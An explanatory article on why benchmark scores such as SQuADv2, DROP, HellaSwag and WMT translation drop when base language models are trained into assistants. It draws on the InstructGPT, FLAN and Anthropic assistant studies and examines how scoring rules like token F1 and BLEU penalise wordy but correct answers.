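# Benchmark losses when base language models are trained into assistants

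## How a base model becomes an assistant, and how its scores are compared

Developers build a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, which covers everything after that, they turn the base model into an assistant model that answers questions and follows instructions. Users much prefer the assistant. Since 2022, however, developers and outside researchers have reported that some scores on tests of question answering, reading comprehension and translation, and on exams, fall during post-training, and that a model's confidence can become a poorer guide to whether it is right. How much of the decline is lost ability depends partly on what post-training does to a model and partly on how testers mark its answers.

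### From text prediction to assistant

A base model continues text. Given a question, it writes something that could plausibly come next in a document containing that question, which may not be an answer. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, gives an example. The researchers showed GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, a few lines of code and asked what the list C was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, A to D, as if the question came from a quiz. InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the same base model, explained what the list stored.

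Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the base model further on example prompts paired with the answers they want. The examples can come from existing material. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) reworded 62 public datasets as instructions, using ten handwritten templates for each. OpenAI instead hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for some 13,000 training prompts, which came from customers and the contractors themselves.

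Writing good answers is slow, and comparing them is quicker. So OpenAI next showed the contractors several answers to the same prompt, up to nine, and had them rank these from best to worst. On the rankings it trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusts these numbers until the difference between two rewards matches the log odds that a contractor prefers one answer to the other:

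P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as an automatic judge. The assistant-in-training writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO, in InstructGPT's case) shifts the model towards answers that score higher. Pushed too far, this turns up answers that the reward model overrates, and OpenAI therefore added a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the instruction-tuned model. The quantity to maximise is, on average over prompts and answers,

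r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π_SFT(y|x) is the same for the instruction-tuned model, and β sets the size of the charge.

This expression doesn't include any benchmark, so a model can gain reward while getting worse at tasks that the contractors rarely saw, such as those resembling reading tests. Of the customer prompts in OpenAI's comparison data, 45.6% were requests to generate text, 2.6% were questions about a supplied passage, and 1.9% were requests to extract information.

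Many developers now replace the reward model and PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Newer recipes often add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### The benchmarks and their marking

Six benchmarks recur in the reports of losses. HellaSwag and MMLU are multiple choice and are scored by accuracy, the share of items on which the model picks the right option. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) took the openings of video captions and how-to articles and offered four continuations of each, only one of them real. A language model wrote the false ones, and the researchers kept those that other models could not easily distinguish from the real one. People get 95.6% of the items right, compared with 25%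 for guessing. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, including practice questions for real exams.

Testers can score a model on either test without having it generate any text. Under likelihood scoring, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options and count the most probable one as its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues ended every MMLU prompt with "Answer: " and compared the probabilities of four tokens, A, B, C and D. For HellaSwag, whose options are whole passages, OpenAI compared the average log probability per token so that long endings weren't penalized for their length. (OpenAI wrote that it chose the option with the *lowest* average, presumably a slip for the highest.) A known weakness of the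 method, Wei and colleagues note, is that if there are many ways of saying yes, the model's probability is spread over all of them, and the literal "yes" on the tester's list may get too low a score.

In generative scoring, the model writes its answer and a program extracts the part to be marked. Generative and likelihood scoring can give an assistant model different scores. After post-training, the model may assign most of the probability at the start of a reply to an opening such as "The correct answer is". Likelihood scoring then compares the probabilities of four letters that the model was unlikely to write at that point. Generative scoring avoids this problem but depends on the program finding the letter wherever the model put it.

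The reading tests need a measure that allows for partly right answers. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, set questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, each with a phrase from the paragraph as its answer, and marked replies in two ways. Exact match is the share of replies identical to a reference answer. Token F1 gives credit for overlap. Both ignore punctuation and the articles a, an and the. For F1, the program treats the reply and the reference as unordered bags of words and computes:

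- precision = matched words / words in the reply
- recall = matched words / words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each question's score is its highest F1 against any of the available references, and the final score is the average over all questions. Papers often report this average on a scale of 0 to 100.

Most later studies use SQuADv2, for which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. On these questions, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0. They make up half of the validation set (5,945 of 11,873), so a model that always abstained would score about 50, and a modest change in how often a model abstains can change its total score considerably. The systems of 2018 used a numerical threshold to abstain. A language model has to abstain in words, and OpenAI's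 prompt specified "Not in background." A model that writes "The passage gives no date" has abstained correctly, but a program that looks for the specified phrase may score it 0.

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a harder reading test. Its 96,567 questions, many about American football games or history, require adding, subtracting, counting or sorting information from a passage. It keeps token F1, except that a reply scores 0 if its numbers do not match those in the reference, however many other words overlap.

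*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) tests knowledge. It contains 95,000 question-and-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, along with documents in which to find the answers. Evaluators commonly withhold the documents so that a language model has to answer from memory, and they count a reply as right if it exactly matches an accepted form of the answer.

The WMT tests come from a yearly machine-translation workshop, now a conference. The model translates sentences, and a program compares the result with a human translation by means of BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences:

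BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the model's output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. Each sequence counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output. Testers compute BLEU over a whole test set and usually multiply it by 100. An assistant model that opens with "Here is the translation:" adds sequences with no match in the reference, which lowers all four shares even if the translation is perfect.

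### Solved examples in the prompt

A tester also has to decide what to put before the question. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, perhaps with an instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples. Both work without training the model. Its parameters stay fixed, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and one can think of it as completing a pattern. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the researchers gave the model an example consisting of an invented word, its definition and a sentence that used it. GPT-3 then wrote fitting sentences for other invented words when given their definitions.

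Including examples in the prompt can change a score as much as a round of training. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 37.7% for the largest GPT-3 without examples and 43.9% with up to five. Wei and colleagues suggest that examples help because a test prompt without them may look unlike anything in the pretraining text. Instruction tuning is meant to make up for this. A base model therefore tends to need the examples more than its assistant does, and an assistant can score higher than its base model zero-shot but lower few-shot on the same questions.

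### A correct answer that scores 0.46

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes a DROP item that shows how much the form of a reply can matter. The passage breaks down a city's population by age. People aged 18 to 24 are the largest group, at 55.2%, followed by those aged 25 to 44, at 15.3%. The under-18s (12.0%) and the two older groups are smaller. The question is "Which age group had the second most people?" and the target answer is "25 to 44".

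A model that writes just "25 to 44" gets precision 1, recall 1 and F1 of 1. Suppose it writes instead: "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44." That is twelve words, or ten once the program has dropped "the" twice. All three words of the target are there, so recall is still 1. But only three of the ten words match, which makes precision 3/10 and

F1 = 2 × 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 + 1) ≈ 0.46

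DROP's special rule does not apply because the numbers in the reply are correct. The model read the passage correctly both times, but it loses more than half the mark when it answers in a full sentence.

A reply of n counted words that includes the whole of an m-word target scores 2m/(m + n), so a sentence of a given length scores lower when the target is shorter. With a one-word target, a correct ten-word sentence scores 0.18. Under SQuAD's plain F1, the wrong answer "18 to 24" would score 0.33 on the item above because it shares the word "to" with the target, and a correct sentence of 16 or more counted words would score lower than that. DROP's number rule does reduce the wrong answer's score to 0.

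People also lose marks for how they word a correct answer. When Rajpurkar and colleagues marked one annotator's SQuAD answers against the others', the answers scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. The mismatches came mostly from inessential words ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough") rather than disagreement about the answer. Preference training can widen the mismatch between a model's reply and the reference answer. OpenAI found that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and suspected this was partly because it had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. OpenAI's testing program also cut every reply at the first line break, so a model that reasoned on one line and answered on the next would have had only its reasoning marked.

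The arithmetic shows that style alone can produce a large drop, but not that it did so in any particular study. OpenAI's few-shot DROP prompt included four other passages with questions and bare answers, which show the model the expected form. A loss that persists under that prompt is therefore harder to attribute to wordiness.

### What a lower score can mean

Researchers use "regression" for a lower score on the same test after post-training than before it, and "alignment tax" for the benchmark performance lost through alignment training. Neither term identifies the cause of the loss, and there are three possibilities. The skill may be weaker, so that the assistant model misreads passages that its base model read correctly. Or the skill may be intact but the old prompt no longer brings it out, because the model no longer performs best when given a series of questions and answers to continue.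 A different prompt should then recover the score. Finally, the model may still give the right answer but in a new form that is marked wrong, as with the full sentence about the age groups. In that case, a human reader, or a program that extracts the answer before comparing it, should recover the lost points.

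## InstructGPT: the first detailed measurement

In 2022 OpenAI published before-and-after scores for its InstructGPT models, most of them in the appendices of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The researchers wanted to make GPT-3 more useful to customers, and their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. But early versions of InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on tests of reading, translation and common sense. OpenAI called this an alignment tax. It worried that the tax would give people a reason to use unaligned models, so it changed the training to reduce the losses.

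The researchers gave four versions of the same model the same tests, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The results therefore help distinguish lost skill from a change in how the model answers.

### Four versions of GPT-3

OpenAI compared GPT-3 base models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with three further-trained versions of each.

The SFT version had only instruction tuning. OpenAI trained it on the contractors' example answers for 16 epochs, or complete passes through the data. After one epoch the model had begun to overfit, getting worse at predicting example answers it had not seen. OpenAI kept training it because the reward model's scores and the contractors' ratings continued to improve.

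The PPO version also had RLHF. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, and in each one the model answered a customer prompt and received a reward. There were only about 31,000 different prompts, so each came up about eight times. One reward model, with 6 billion parameters, scored the answers at all three sizes. (OpenAI had built it from a copy of GPT-3 that it had trained on nine public datasets, DROP among them. The assistants did not get that training, and OpenAI found similar results when it built the reward model from plain GPT-3.)

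PPO-ptx had the same RLHF with pretraining text mixed in. This is the version that OpenAI means by "InstructGPT" unless it specifies otherwise.

OpenAI started PPO and PPO-ptx from a different instruction-tuned model than the one labeled SFT. The starting model was trained on the example answers for only 2 epochs, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The difference between an SFT score and a PPO score therefore does not measure what RLHF did to the SFT model.

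OpenAI's test prompts usually began with an instruction, followed by the passage or sentence and the question. The model generated its reply by choosing the most probable token at each step, and OpenAI kept only the first line. Few-shot prompts added four passages with answered questions for SQuADv2 and DROP, and 15 solved examples for HellaSwag and translation.

OpenAI also used three tests that appear less often in later studies. In QuAC, the model answers a series of questions about one passage and is scored by token F1. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, it identifies the noun a pronoun refers to, such as "she" in "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry." In RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), it judges whether a given conclusion follows from a passage.

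### The PPO-ptx objective

PPO-ptx adds one term to the RLHF objective. OpenAI maximised

E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

where E stands for an average. In the first average, x is a customer prompt and y is the reply that the model in training writes to it. In the second, z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data.

The reward model computes r(x, y), which OpenAI shifted so that the contractors' example answers averaged 0. If one answer's reward is one unit higher than another's, the reward model predicts that a contractor would prefer it about 73% of the time.

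The β term is the KL penalty, and π_SFT here is the two-epoch model that PPO started from. OpenAI set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty light. A reply has to become e⁵⁰ times as probable as it was under π_SFT before the penalty cancels one unit of reward.

The last term is the ordinary pretraining objective. In it, log π(z) is the log probability that the model assigns to a piece of existing text, and γ sets how much this counts relative to the reward. OpenAI used a γ of 27.8. Setting γ to 0 removes the term and gives the PPO version.

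The KL penalty and the pretraining term both keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, but on different text. The KL penalty depends only on the model's replies to customer prompts, so it could stay small even if the model changed how it continues a French sentence, or a Wikipedia paragraph followed by a list of questions. The pretraining term covers a broad sample of internet text, where such passages are more likely to appear.

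For each small batch, the program worked out how the parameters should change to raise the reward, then how they should change to predict the pretraining text better. It multiplied the second change by 27.8 and added the two. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every episode, or about two million in all. With a ratio of four, the model's predictions of pretraining text often got worse during training. A ratio of 32 gave better contractor ratings in preliminary runs but made training several times slower, while a ratio of eight only doubled the training time. Even so, training the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

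### Scores with solved examples

The 175-billion-parameter models scored as follows on few-shot prompts.

| Test | Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | F1 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | F1 | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag | accuracy | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |
| French to English (WMT 2015) | BLEU | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
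| QuAC | F1 | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| Winograd | accuracy | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.654 | 0.788 |
| RTE | accuracy | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.711 | 0.765 |

Without pretraining text, PPO scored below GPT-3 on six of the seven tests. The largest falls were nearly 18 points on SQuADv2 and more than 13 BLEU on translation. PPO-ptx, which added pretraining text, matched GPT-3 again on SQuADv2 and beat it on HellaSwag and QuAC. It got one fewer Winograd question right than GPT-3, and remained about 2 points behind on DROP and 3 BLEU behind on translation. On RTE, all three trained versions scored above GPT-3, with PPO-ptx 15 points ahead.

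Since these prompts contain solved examples, wordiness is a less likely cause of the losses. On SQuADv2, PPO scored 51.95, barely above the score of about 50 that a model would get by always abstaining. PPO may have read the passages badly, but the whole 17.8-point fall could also come from the unanswerable half of the questions. That would require PPO to fail to abstain in the expected words on about 2,100 more of them than GPT-3 did, or just over a third of that half. OpenAI's table gives one score for both halves, so it doesn't show which happened.

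The HellaSwag losses can't come from wordy replies, because the model writes nothing on that test. The SFT model lost 5 points and the PPO model lost 3. Plausibly, 16 epochs of training on contractors' answers made the model worse at judging which caption or how-to sentence is likely to come next. Adding pretraining text to the training removed the loss and raised the model's score above GPT-3's, which would fit this explanation.

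Wordiness also doesn't easily explain the drop on Winograd. OpenAI's program looked for the target inside the reply, or the reply inside the target, so a full sentence naming the right person would have passed. (The paper's word for the target is "pronoun", presumably a slip for "noun".) PPO got 68 of the 104 questions right, and GPT-3 got 83. With so few questions, a difference of one or two between versions means nothing. RTE is small too, at 277 questions, but PPO-ptx's gain there was 42 questions.

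BLEU does not capture everything about an assistant's translations, but that is a separate subject. OpenAI's translation figures also lack error bars because its software did not report any.

### Scores without examples

Zero-shot, the same models give a different picture, above all on DROP.

| Test | Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | F1 | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
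| SQuADv2 | F1 | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| HellaSwag | accuracy | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |
| French to English (WMT 2015) | BLEU | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| QuAC | F1 | 42.55 | 45.22 | 34.52 | 41.60 |
| Winograd | accuracy | 0.740 | 0.654 | 0.683 | 0.731 |
| RTE | accuracy | 0.563 | 0.570 | 0.704 | 0.668 |

The SFT version already scores nearly 12 points below GPT-3 on DROP. PPO scores slightly lower, and PPO-ptx, which adds pretraining text, only returns to about the SFT score. Taken alone, this row would suggest that instruction tuning damaged the model's ability to read a passage and do arithmetic with its contents.

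With four solved passages in the prompt, SFT scores 35.85, slightly above GPT-3. The examples raise SFT's score by 20 points and PPO-ptx's by 18, but GPT-3's by only 8. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's parameters, so the SFT version must still have had the skill when it was tested zero-shot. Either the zero-shot prompt did not bring it out, or the scoring program did not recognise it in the reply.

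A few extra words per answer would be enough to lower the score this much. If the SFT version found the same answers without examples as with them, but replied "It was 12 yards" where the reference is "12", one of its four words would match, giving an F1 of 0.4. Multiplying every answer's score by 0.4 would lower the average from 35.85 to 14.3, close to the 15.79 that OpenAI measured. This is only an illustration, since DROP's answers vary in length and the table doesn't include reply lengths. OpenAI released the models' replies on all the tests that have the model write text, so others can check.

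The smaller models' scores also suggest that answer format limits zero-shot performance. Zero-shot DROP rises from 17.68 for the smallest GPT-3 to 27.53 for the largest. The three PPO-ptx models, from smallest to largest, score 14.71, 10.64 and 15.23, so the largest gains only 0.52 points over the smallest despite being more than a hundred times its size. With solved examples, the same three score 23.89, 29.39 and 33.34, so larger models again score higher.

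Leaving out examples hurts SQuADv2 results less, possibly because of OpenAI's prompt format. The prompt lists earlier questions about the same passage with their answers, so even a zero-shot prompt can show what an answer should look like. QuAC uses the same format, and the SFT version beats GPT-3 on it without extra examples. The DROP prompt has only one passage and one question, so without extra examples it shows no sample answer.

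OpenAI wrote that PPO-ptx "still lags behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2, and translation", citing its few-shot chart. The conference version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* repeats the claim. The few-shot scores support this for DROP and translation, but not for SQuADv2 at the largest size, where PPO-ptx scores 69.93 and GPT-3 69.75, or at 6 billion parameters, where PPO-ptx leads by more than a point. PPO-ptx does lag on SQuADv2 in the zero-shot scores, by 4.5 points for the largest model and over 11 for the 6-billion-parameter one. Adding pretraining text to the smaller model's training barely changed its zero-shot SQuADv2 score (47.42 for PPO, 47.23 for PPO-ptx), much as on DROP.

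OpenAI's researchers also wrote that PPO's regressions appear "particularly in the few-shot setting". In the largest model, however, the losses on SQuADv2, DROP, HellaSwag and translation are all bigger without examples. The remark fits the 6-billion-parameter model better, on tests where the base model has trouble identifying the task. One is SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which the model classifies a snippet of text as positive or negative. Zero-shot, GPT-3 at that size scores 0.616 and PPO 0.820, a gain of 20 points. With 15 examples, GPT-3 scores 0.930 and PPO 0.880, a loss of 5 points, so a tester who used only one kind of prompt would miss either the gain or the loss.

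### Losses at the three sizes

OpenAI's few-shot scores do not show that larger models can learn new habits through PPO without losing old skills. The table gives each trained model's score minus GPT-3's score at the same size, with HellaSwag in percentage points.

| Test | PPO, 1.3B | PPO, 6B | PPO, 175B | PPO-ptx, 1.3B | PPO-ptx, 6B | PPO-ptx, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −10.75 | −9.99 | −17.80 | −0.53 | +1.45 | +0.18 |
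| DROP | −3.82 | −2.97 | −7.49 | −1.54 | −0.69 | −1.93 |
| QuAC | −4.21 | −1.15 | −9.38 | +3.38 | +0.64 | +1.61 |
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
| French to English | −9.72 | −5.53 | −13.35 | −3.70 | −1.93 | −3.17 |

On all five tests, PPO lowered the mid-sized model's score the least and the largest model's the most. The largest PPO model scored below the mid-sized one on SQuADv2, QuAC and translation, despite having almost thirty times as many parameters.

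These results are not enough to conclude that RLHF does more harm to bigger models. Limited compute meant that OpenAI tried only two learning rates (the size of each change to the parameters) at 175 billion parameters, while it scanned a tenfold range at the smaller sizes. It chose the final models by contractors' ratings, without considering benchmark scores. The table also has only one final model of each kind at each size, so an unlucky training run at 175 billion parameters would look the same as an effect of size. Other laboratories have since varied size more systematically.

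The SFT version's few-shot loss on SQuADv2, by contrast, shrinks as the model grows, from 12.2 points to 8.4 to 3.9. On DROP, it trails GPT-3 by 1.6 points at the smallest size and is slightly ahead at the two larger sizes. Translation shows no such trend, with losses of 6.6, 3.7 and 4.9 BLEU.

### Attempts to repair the scores

OpenAI's researchers developed the fix on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and tested it on SQuADv2 and DROP. They trained the model with a range of values for γ, the weight of the pretraining term, and both scores recovered when γ was 20 or more. A higher γ also lowers the model's reward on held-out prompts, but at the best values the reduction was small, and the exact setting hardly affected the contractors' ratings. OpenAI chose 27.8, which also worked well for the larger models.

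OpenAI chose γ using SQuADv2 and DROP scores, so the recovery on those two tests could partly reflect that choice. The other tests are a fairer check. At 175 billion parameters, PPO had lowered few-shot scores on HellaSwag, QuAC and Winograd, and PPO-ptx brought all three to within about a point of GPT-3 or above it. PPO-ptx recovered about three quarters of the loss on both translation and DROP, so using DROP to choose γ does not seem to have exaggerated the recovery much.

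Raising β would have been a simpler fix, because it needs no pretraining data and does not double the training time. OpenAI tried this with γ at 0. It used plain GPT-3 as the reference model for the KL penalty, so that the penalty would pull the trained model towards the one whose scores OpenAI wanted to recover. It then raised β in steps to 2.0, 100 times the default. At that setting, a reply loses a full unit of reward if the trained model is only 1.65 times as likely as GPT-3 to produce it. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. Using the model from which PPO started as the reference gave similar results.

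OpenAI concluded that the pretraining data is critical to keeping the base model's capabilities. The experiment supports this for a small model and two reading tests. The conclusion is also consistent with the penalty applying only to replies to customer prompts. OpenAI also couldn't leave β high in PPO-ptx, because contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 2. They also rated models poorly with β at 0, and the best values were between 0.01 and 0.02.

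OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number, in three runs with different random seeds. On both SQuADv2 and DROP, the model scored above GPT-3 at the start and slightly below it at the end. Mixing in pretraining text at this strength slowed the decline but did not stop it. OpenAI also found that training beyond 256,000 episodes did not improve contractors' ratings at this size.

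If the model scored above GPT-3 at the start of those RLHF runs, then two epochs of instruction tuning with some pretraining text had not hurt these two scores. The SFT version of the same size, after 16 epochs on example answers alone, scored 46.62 on few-shot SQuADv2 against GPT-3's 58.86. Much of the SFT loss at this size would therefore probably be due to the longer training and the lack of pretraining text, and would not be an inevitable result of instruction tuning. PPO's fall of nearly 11 points on SQuADv2 must then have happened during RLHF. It is unclear whether the same holds at 175 billion parameters, because the results table doesn't include the models from which PPO started.

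### What else the pretraining text changed

Adding pretraining text to reduce the benchmark losses made no large difference to which answers contractors preferred, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than PPO on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

OpenAI had reasons to doubt that the benchmark scores mattered much to its customers. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what they used its models for. The researchers also trained one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from Wei and colleagues' collection of reworded public datasets, and another on a similar collection called T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the first model's 78% of the time and to the second's 79% of the time. Training on benchmark-style tasks made GPT-3 a better assistant than it was without a prompt, but not as good as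 the SFT version.

Mixing in pretraining text also undid a change in how the model divided probability between similar sentences. OpenAI tested the models on Winogender, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she". It measured the entropy of the choice in bits, which is 1 when the model gives both sentences equal probability and 0 when it is certain of one. For the largest model, the average was 0.735 for GPT-3, 0.503 for SFT, 0.618 for PPO and 0.737 for PPO-ptx. A 79 to 21 split has an entropy of about 0.735, and an 89 to 11 split about 0.5. CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs covering other stereotypes, showed the same pattern. OpenAI included these tests to measure bias, but said the instructed models seemed more certain of their outputs whether or not those outputs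 were stereotyped.

Models trained with the added pretraining text scored lower on *TruthfulQA* than those trained without it. The test has 817 short questions, many of which invite a popular myth as the answer, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With six example questions in the prompt, 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 75% for PPO and 69% for PPO-ptx. The gap was much wider in the smallest models, at 52% for PPO and 29% for PPO-ptx. OpenAI warned that pretraining text could make undesirable behaviour more likely if the text contains it, and repeating common myths would be an example.

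Those percentages come from language models that OpenAI used to score the answers automatically, and they overstated PPO's gains. The researchers' acknowledgements thank two of *TruthfulQA*'s creators for pointing this out. When human raters scored the answers, the improvements over GPT-3 were small but statistically significant, except in the smallest PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3.

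## Training experiments that vary model size and recipe

OpenAI's scores don't show whether a model's size affects its benchmark losses, because the company tried few settings on its largest model. Other groups have since trained base models into assistants and tested each model before and after. Some repeated the training at many sizes, while others kept the size fixed and changed the recipe, for instance by running RLHF for longer or limiting which parameters could change.

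### Instruction tuning at five sizes

Wei and colleagues at Google used their collection of reworded datasets to test the effect of model size. They sorted the 62 datasets into twelve types of task and kept whole types out of the training, so that a model tested on trivia had seen no trivia questions during instruction tuning. For the size experiment, they kept out closed-book question answering, commonsense reasoning, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another, as in RTE). They then tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 other tasks.

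Tuning substantially raised the average score on the unseen tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning 40 tasks may use up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to apply what it has learned about following instructions. They did not test this explanation. They also cite an experiment in which instruction tuning with solved examples improved the few-shot scores of BART, a 140-million-parameter model, on unseen tasks. Whether tuning helps or hurts a small model may therefore depend on the recipe.

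### Gains that solved examples had already produced

FLAN, the tuned 137-billion-parameter model, scored far above its base model on many zero-shot tests. The difference was often much smaller when both models' prompts included solved examples. FLAN's scores in the table are averages over several wordings of the instruction, and for each test, its tuning data excluded that type of task.

| Test | Measure | Base, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
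|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | exact match | 18.4 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | accuracy | 51.0 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| French to English (WMT 2014) | BLEU | 7.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 38.0 |
| English to Romanian (WMT 2016) | BLEU | 3.5 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 20.5 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | accuracy | 79.5 | 92.2 | 83.7 | 93.3 |
| SQuADv2 | F1 | 11.1 | 40.9 | 34.9 | 40.8 |

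On TriviaQA, tuning tripled the zero-shot score, but giving the base model ten solved examples had the same effect, so it must already have been able to produce the answers. On translation into Romanian, the tuned model, FLAN, scored 13 BLEU higher than the base model without examples but more than 2 BLEU lower with them, even though FLAN was given nine examples and the base model five.

FLAN scored lower on SQuADv2 than a model that always abstained, which would get about 50. On the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, FLAN scored 79.5 zero-shot. If it did equally well on the answerable half of SQuADv2 and never abstained in the expected words, it would score about 40, close to what Wei and colleagues measured. FLAN may therefore read passages well but fail almost every question that calls for abstention.

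Instruction tuning did little for tests that already resemble text completion. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference. It scored 56.4% on HellaSwag, against 57.0% for the base model, and 67.3% against 68.3% on Winogrande, a larger test in the style of the Winograd questions. These losses are small, and FLAN's Winogrande score varied by more than that between wordings of the instruction. Wei and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to instructions being redundant when the task is simply to continue a text.

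They also compared the two models in a way that depends less on the choice of prompt. They froze each model's parameters and trained ten vectors, placed before each question, to make the right answers more probable. With all the available training questions, FLAN scored higher on all eight language-understanding tests. The smallest gap was 85.1 to 84.8 on ReCoRD, a reading test, and the largest was 74.0 to 54.9 on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. This is good evidence that tuning had not damaged the skills behind those eight tests, which did not include DROP or translation.

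The wording of the tuning data strongly affected the model's scores. Wei and colleagues tuned the same base model on the same kinds of example without the instructions, leaving just a question or a sentence and the desired output. This version averaged 25.5 on closed-book questions, compared with 56.6 for the version tuned with instructions, and 15.0 on translation, compared with 30.7. The tests did contain instructions, which this version had not been trained to follow. A third version, tuned on examples that each began with the name of their dataset, reached only 40.8 on closed-book questions even when the test prompts used the same labels.

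### A prompt that lowers small models' scores

A pattern similar to FLAN's can appear without any further training, so FLAN's results alone don't show that instruction tuning overwrites skills in small models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made base models behave like assistants by giving them a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. A base model that continues this text tends to carry on in the assistant's role.

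The Anthropic researchers had seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They ran versions further trained on Python code through two programming tests, with and without the prompt. In one of the tests, HumanEval, the model writes a function from its first line and a description, and the tester runs the resulting code. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better.

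The small models can't have forgotten how to program, since their parameters were the same in both conditions. Askell and colleagues think the prompt confused them. A small model that scores lower after assistant training may be confused in the same way if its test prompts present each question as part of a conversation with an assistant. Comparing scores before and after training doesn't distinguish this confusion from forgetting.

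A prompt of 4,600 words takes up space and has to be processed each time, so Askell and colleagues also trained its effect into the models, a method they call context distillation. If C is the prompt and X is ordinary text, they minimised

D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X))

where p₀ is the original model's distribution over text when it has seen the prompt, p is the new model's distribution without the prompt, and D_KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the second distribution is from the first. This differs from training the model on the prompt itself. Their illustration uses a prompt that counts from 1 to 63. A model that has just read it expects 64. A model trained on the same list as text would expect to see more lists like it, but would have no reason to start one at 64.

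Askell and colleagues tested both the prompt and context distillation on Lambada, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Each method lowered scores a little, by an amount that did not clearly depend on model size. Changing the test's formatting made a much larger difference. They concluded that this kind of intervention causes little alignment tax in large models, but cautioned that more intensive training might cause more.

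### RLHF at Anthropic

Anthropic tried such training the following year, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started from context-distilled models and applied RLHF without first instruction-tuning them on example answers. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with everyday text tasks and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on both sets of choices and used PPO to train assistants of several sizes. Unlike OpenAI, they did not mix in pretraining text.

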